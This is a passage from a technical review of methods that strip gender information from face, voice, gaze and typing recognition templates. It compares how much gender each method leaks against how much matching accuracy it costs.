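The proof also assumes that each person has a single, permanent label. The labels in these experiments fit this assumption because they come from lists of public figures. If a person's gender changes or fits neither label, knowing who they are doesn't determine which label a classifier should give. The proof also assumes perfect recognition, but real matchers make mistakes, so their templates don't necessarily reveal gender completely, even to someone with a full list.

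### TEMPER compared with ten earlier methods

Experiments are needed to measure how much current methods weaken identity matching when they remove gender. TEMPER, a method by Öztürk and colleagues, replaces a 512-number ArcFace template with a shorter one of, for example, 22 or 42 numbers. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The weights start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which templates vary most. Training then adjusts the weights for two purposes.

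The first is to make a gender classifier as undecided as possible. The classifier keeps learning while the weights change, and the loss rewards a prediction of 50% for each gender, so the training has no reason to flip labels. On its own, this would have a useless solution, which is to give everybody the same template. A further term therefore penalises changes in how similar two pictures of the same person are:

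L = average of (rᵢ·rⱼ − xᵢ·xⱼ)²

The average covers pairs of pictures of the same person. Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the old templates, rᵢ and rⱼ are the new ones, and each product is a cosine similarity.

To measure leakage, the researchers discarded the classifier used in training and trained four kinds of attacker on the finished templates. One of them, a nearest-neighbour vote, works much like the comparison attack. The researchers report the result of the attacker with the highest balanced accuracy. Training new attackers matters, as a variant of TEMPER shows. The classifier used in training was right at most 51.8% of the time, but a newly trained one reached at least 62.2%.

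They tested matching on IJB-C, a difficult collection of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. For each method, the table gives the true match rate (TMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, using the best setting that keeps gender leakage within the stated limit. Unprotected templates have a TMR of 97.6% and gender leakage of 96.0%. The FaRM method was first developed for text.

| Gender leakage at most | 52.5% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
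|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 94.6% |

TEMPER comes first at every limit. Near chance, it accepts 824 of 1,000 same-person pairs, while FaRM, the best earlier method, accepts 767 and unprotected templates 976. The researchers resampled the people in the test 1,000 times, and TEMPER's lead held at the 95% confidence level. However, they chose each method's best settings on the test data, which they note favours methods with many settings. They tried 35 settings of TEMPER for gender, 15 of FaRM and five of PE-MIU, so the lead is probably a little smaller than it looks.

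PE-MIU does better here than against the attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues because its privacy depends on block size. Very small blocks keep leakage close to chance but make matching less accurate. When blocks held 32 numbers or more, an attacker who recovered the order of the blocks came within 11 percentage points of the leakage without protection.

Several older methods did much worse than originally reported. SensitiveNets reported a gender accuracy of 54.6%, but when Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt the method, none of its settings brought leakage below 92%. The method has no public code, so their version may differ from the original. PFRNet could reduce leakage to chance, but only by making all templates so alike that its TMR fell below 0.1%. A low leakage figure is therefore meaningless without the matching rate for the same setting.

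Shortening the template accounts for most of TEMPER's reduction in gender leakage. Keeping only the 22 leading principal components, without using any gender labels, lowered leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, with a TMR of 82.3%. TEMPER's training at the same template length lowered leakage further, to 52.2%.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

TEMPER lowers TMR by 15.2 percentage points when it brings gender classification accuracy close to chance. A rough calculation suggests that very little of this drop comes from losing the gender information itself.

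Suppose gender were independent of everything else in the template. Without it, the matcher could no longer reject a pair of photographs just because one shows a man and the other a woman, so false matches would about double in a group with equal numbers of men and women. To restore an FMR of one in 1,000, the operator would need the threshold that previously gave one in 2,000. Unprotected templates have a TMR of 97.6% at an FMR of one in 1,000 and 96.3% at one in 10,000, so the stricter threshold would lower the TMR by less than 1.3 percentage points.

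The other 14 points or so must have another cause. Either gender is spread over many features that also distinguish one woman from another, or TEMPER removes more than it needs to. The results fit both explanations, but the steep rise in the table, from 82.4% at a leakage of 52.5% to 92.1% at 55%, suggests that removing the last traces of gender is especially harmful to matching.

Whatever its cause, the loss of matching accuracy is too large for strict uses. At an FMR of one in 10,000, which NIST requires for logging in with a face, TEMPER's TMR is 71.0% when gender leakage is near chance and 92.9% when leakage is allowed to reach 70%. NIST also recommends that a system reject fewer than 5% of same-person pairs. Unprotected templates meet this recommendation, with a TMR of 96.3%, but TEMPER doesn't at either setting. These results are from IJB-C, which is harder than a typical login. On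 LFW, TEMPER with leakage near chance still made the right decision for 97.2% of pairs, compared with 99.8% without protection.

Attackers also did better with better training data. When the researchers trained attackers on half the people in IJB-C and tested them on the other half, one setting that had been near chance leaked 53.6%, just over their limit, while another stayed within it. TEMPER's protection of ethnicity failed the same test. Every tested setting rose above the limit, and one went from 36.2% to 53.4%, where chance is 25%.

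TEMPER protects only stored templates. An ordinary gender classifier can still infer gender from any photograph that the database keeps or a thief obtains.

### Encrypting the template

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can compare two encrypted templates and return an encrypted score that only the holder of the secret key can read. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) shorten each template to 64 numbers, encrypt it, and then apply PolyProtect, a scrambling formula with different settings for each person.

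With ArcFace templates from CelebSet, which has pictures of 80 celebrities, gender accuracy fell from 98.12% to 52.22%, while the share of people correctly identified fell only from 99.42% to 96.95%. On photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, gender accuracy fell from 95.25% to 49.50% and identification from 85.06% to 84.28%. The encryption caused nearly all of the drop in gender accuracy, which was still 97.35% on CelebSet with PolyProtect alone. Random noise strong enough to hide gender reduced identification to 1.28%.

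These figures are better than TEMPER's, but they measure something different, because Kaushik and colleagues trained their gender classifiers on the characters of the encrypted file, which should look random to anyone without the key. The 52.22% is almost exactly the share of men in CelebSet, 52.5%, as if the classifier had called nearly everyone male. Gender is still in the template, and whoever has the secret key can decrypt it and read the gender, unless the scrambling stops them. Encryption protects a gym's members from a thief or a cloud provider, but not from the gym itself if it holds the key and wants to sort them by gender.

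The encrypted comparison is also slow. It took about 1.1 seconds with 64 numbers and 9.5 seconds with 512.

Access to scores is another weak point. Osorio-Roig and colleagues consider encryption a defence against their attack because it hides the scores from outsiders. Someone who is allowed to compare pictures of their choice and see the results could still carry out the attack. Even a yes-or-no result can reveal something about gender, since a false match is probably with a person of the same gender. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%, the attacker's best-scoring picture produced a false match between almost never and 61% of the time, depending on the method and the collections.

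Systems that transform templates without encrypting them are easier to attack. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) extracted ordinary-looking templates from the protected templates of privacy-preserving face recognition systems and used them to generate faces that still showed gender, age and skin colour.

### Storing no template

*A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst, 2025) presents MOTE, a method that stores a small neural network for each person instead of a template. At enrolment, MOTE generates artificial variations of one template of the person, trains the network to distinguish them from other people's templates, and keeps only the network. When somebody later claims to be that person, the network receives the template of the new photograph and outputs the probability that the claim is true.

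When the researchers tried the comparison attack on the method with ArcFace, its balanced accuracy was between 50.00% and 50.29% on three collections, compared with 80% to 84% against PFRNet and 89% to 93% against PE-MIU. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the share of same-person pairs rejected rose from 3.87% to 5.58% on Adience and from 2.56% to 2.60% on LFW. With MagFace, another recognition network, rejections on Adience rose more, from 3.55% to 9.87%. The method stores 297 kilobytes per person instead of 39, and enrolment takes several seconds instead of about a tenth of a second.

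An accuracy of exactly 50.00% is suspicious because an attacker who gives everyone the same label also gets it. Groß and colleagues confirm that this happened and explain that the networks of different people have no common scale, so their scores can't be compared. Öztürk and colleagues saw a similar effect when a badly prepared attacker called every face male and scored 50.0%, while a better one reached 70.4% on the same templates.

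Someone who steals a person's MOTE network could mount a better attack by feeding it the templates of many men and many women and seeing which group scores higher. All the scores would come from the same network, so the missing common scale wouldn't matter. Struppek and colleagues used this idea to infer the gender of people whom a recognition network had been trained to identify. Until somebody tries it on MOTE, the figures near 50% show resistance to only one attack.

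### Voices, eye movements and typing

Systems can also recognise people by how they speak, look around, type or walk, and templates of this behaviour reveal gender too. Khan and colleagues examined 11 recognition models and tried four methods of removing gender from the models' templates. The table shows the method that worked best in each of five cases.

| Template | Gender accuracy: before | After | EER: before | After |
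|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN) | 86.1% | 52.1% | 0.90% | 0.97% |
| Voice (WavLM) | 94.8% | 57.0% | 4.64% | 4.84% |
| Eye movements (GazeBase) | 77.8% | 69.9% | 8.77% | 8.77% |
| Eye movements (GazeBaseVR) | 65.5% | 54.4% | 7.34% | 8.33% |
| Touchscreen input (FETA) | 62.0% | 50.0% | 15.42% | 16.16% |

The voice results are remarkable because voices reveal gender clearly. For one model, gender classification accuracy fell almost to chance, while the EER rose by only 0.07 percentage points. If that holds at strict thresholds, hiding gender from strangers can leave recognition accuracy nearly unchanged for some kinds of biometric data, whatever the proof implies for people who can be identified.

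Khan and colleagues conclude that whether gender can be removed depends more on how the templates are arranged than on how much they leak. They argue that gender has its own directions in voice templates, so a method can delete these and leave identity intact, whereas gender and identity overlap in typing templates. This is plausible, but they inferred the arrangement from how well removal worked and did not measure it separately. Their typing results are also less clear-cut than this explanation. One method made gender predictions from the touchscreen model useless with a small loss of accuracy, but it increased leakage in another model trained on the same data.

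Khan and colleagues' evidence is weaker than TEMPER's because the EER can hide losses at strict thresholds and they did not report trying the comparison attack. Their results also depend on choosing the right method for each model. On the voice model in the first row, the four methods left gender accuracy between 52.1% and 75.6%.

### What would settle the dispute

For face templates, a stricter version of the comparison by Öztürk and colleagues would have each developer choose settings on one collection of faces and an independent group test the finished method on another. That group would train new attackers on people from the same population as the targets and also run the comparison attack. It would report both the leakage and the true match rate at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

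The same experiment is more demanding with altered images because an attacker can retrain a classifier on the pictures as well as the templates. After the 2024 attack, retrained classifiers still had 76% to 87% accuracy, and the studies of semi-adversarial networks used only classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. An image method would have to bring newly trained classifiers close to 50% accuracy on people not in their training data, with templates from several recognition networks. The altered picture would also still have to match an unaltered one of the same person.

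To find out how much of the drop in TMR is unavoidable, one could measure how much an ordinary matcher gains from gender alone. This would mean setting the threshold using only different-person pairs of the same gender, where gender can't help the matcher, and recording how far the TMR falls. If a removal method reduced gender classification to chance without lowering the TMR by more than that, gender and identity would be separable in practice. If the drop stayed much larger as methods improved, that would suggest the two are linked in the face itself, though only a proof that covers strangers could show that no better method exists.
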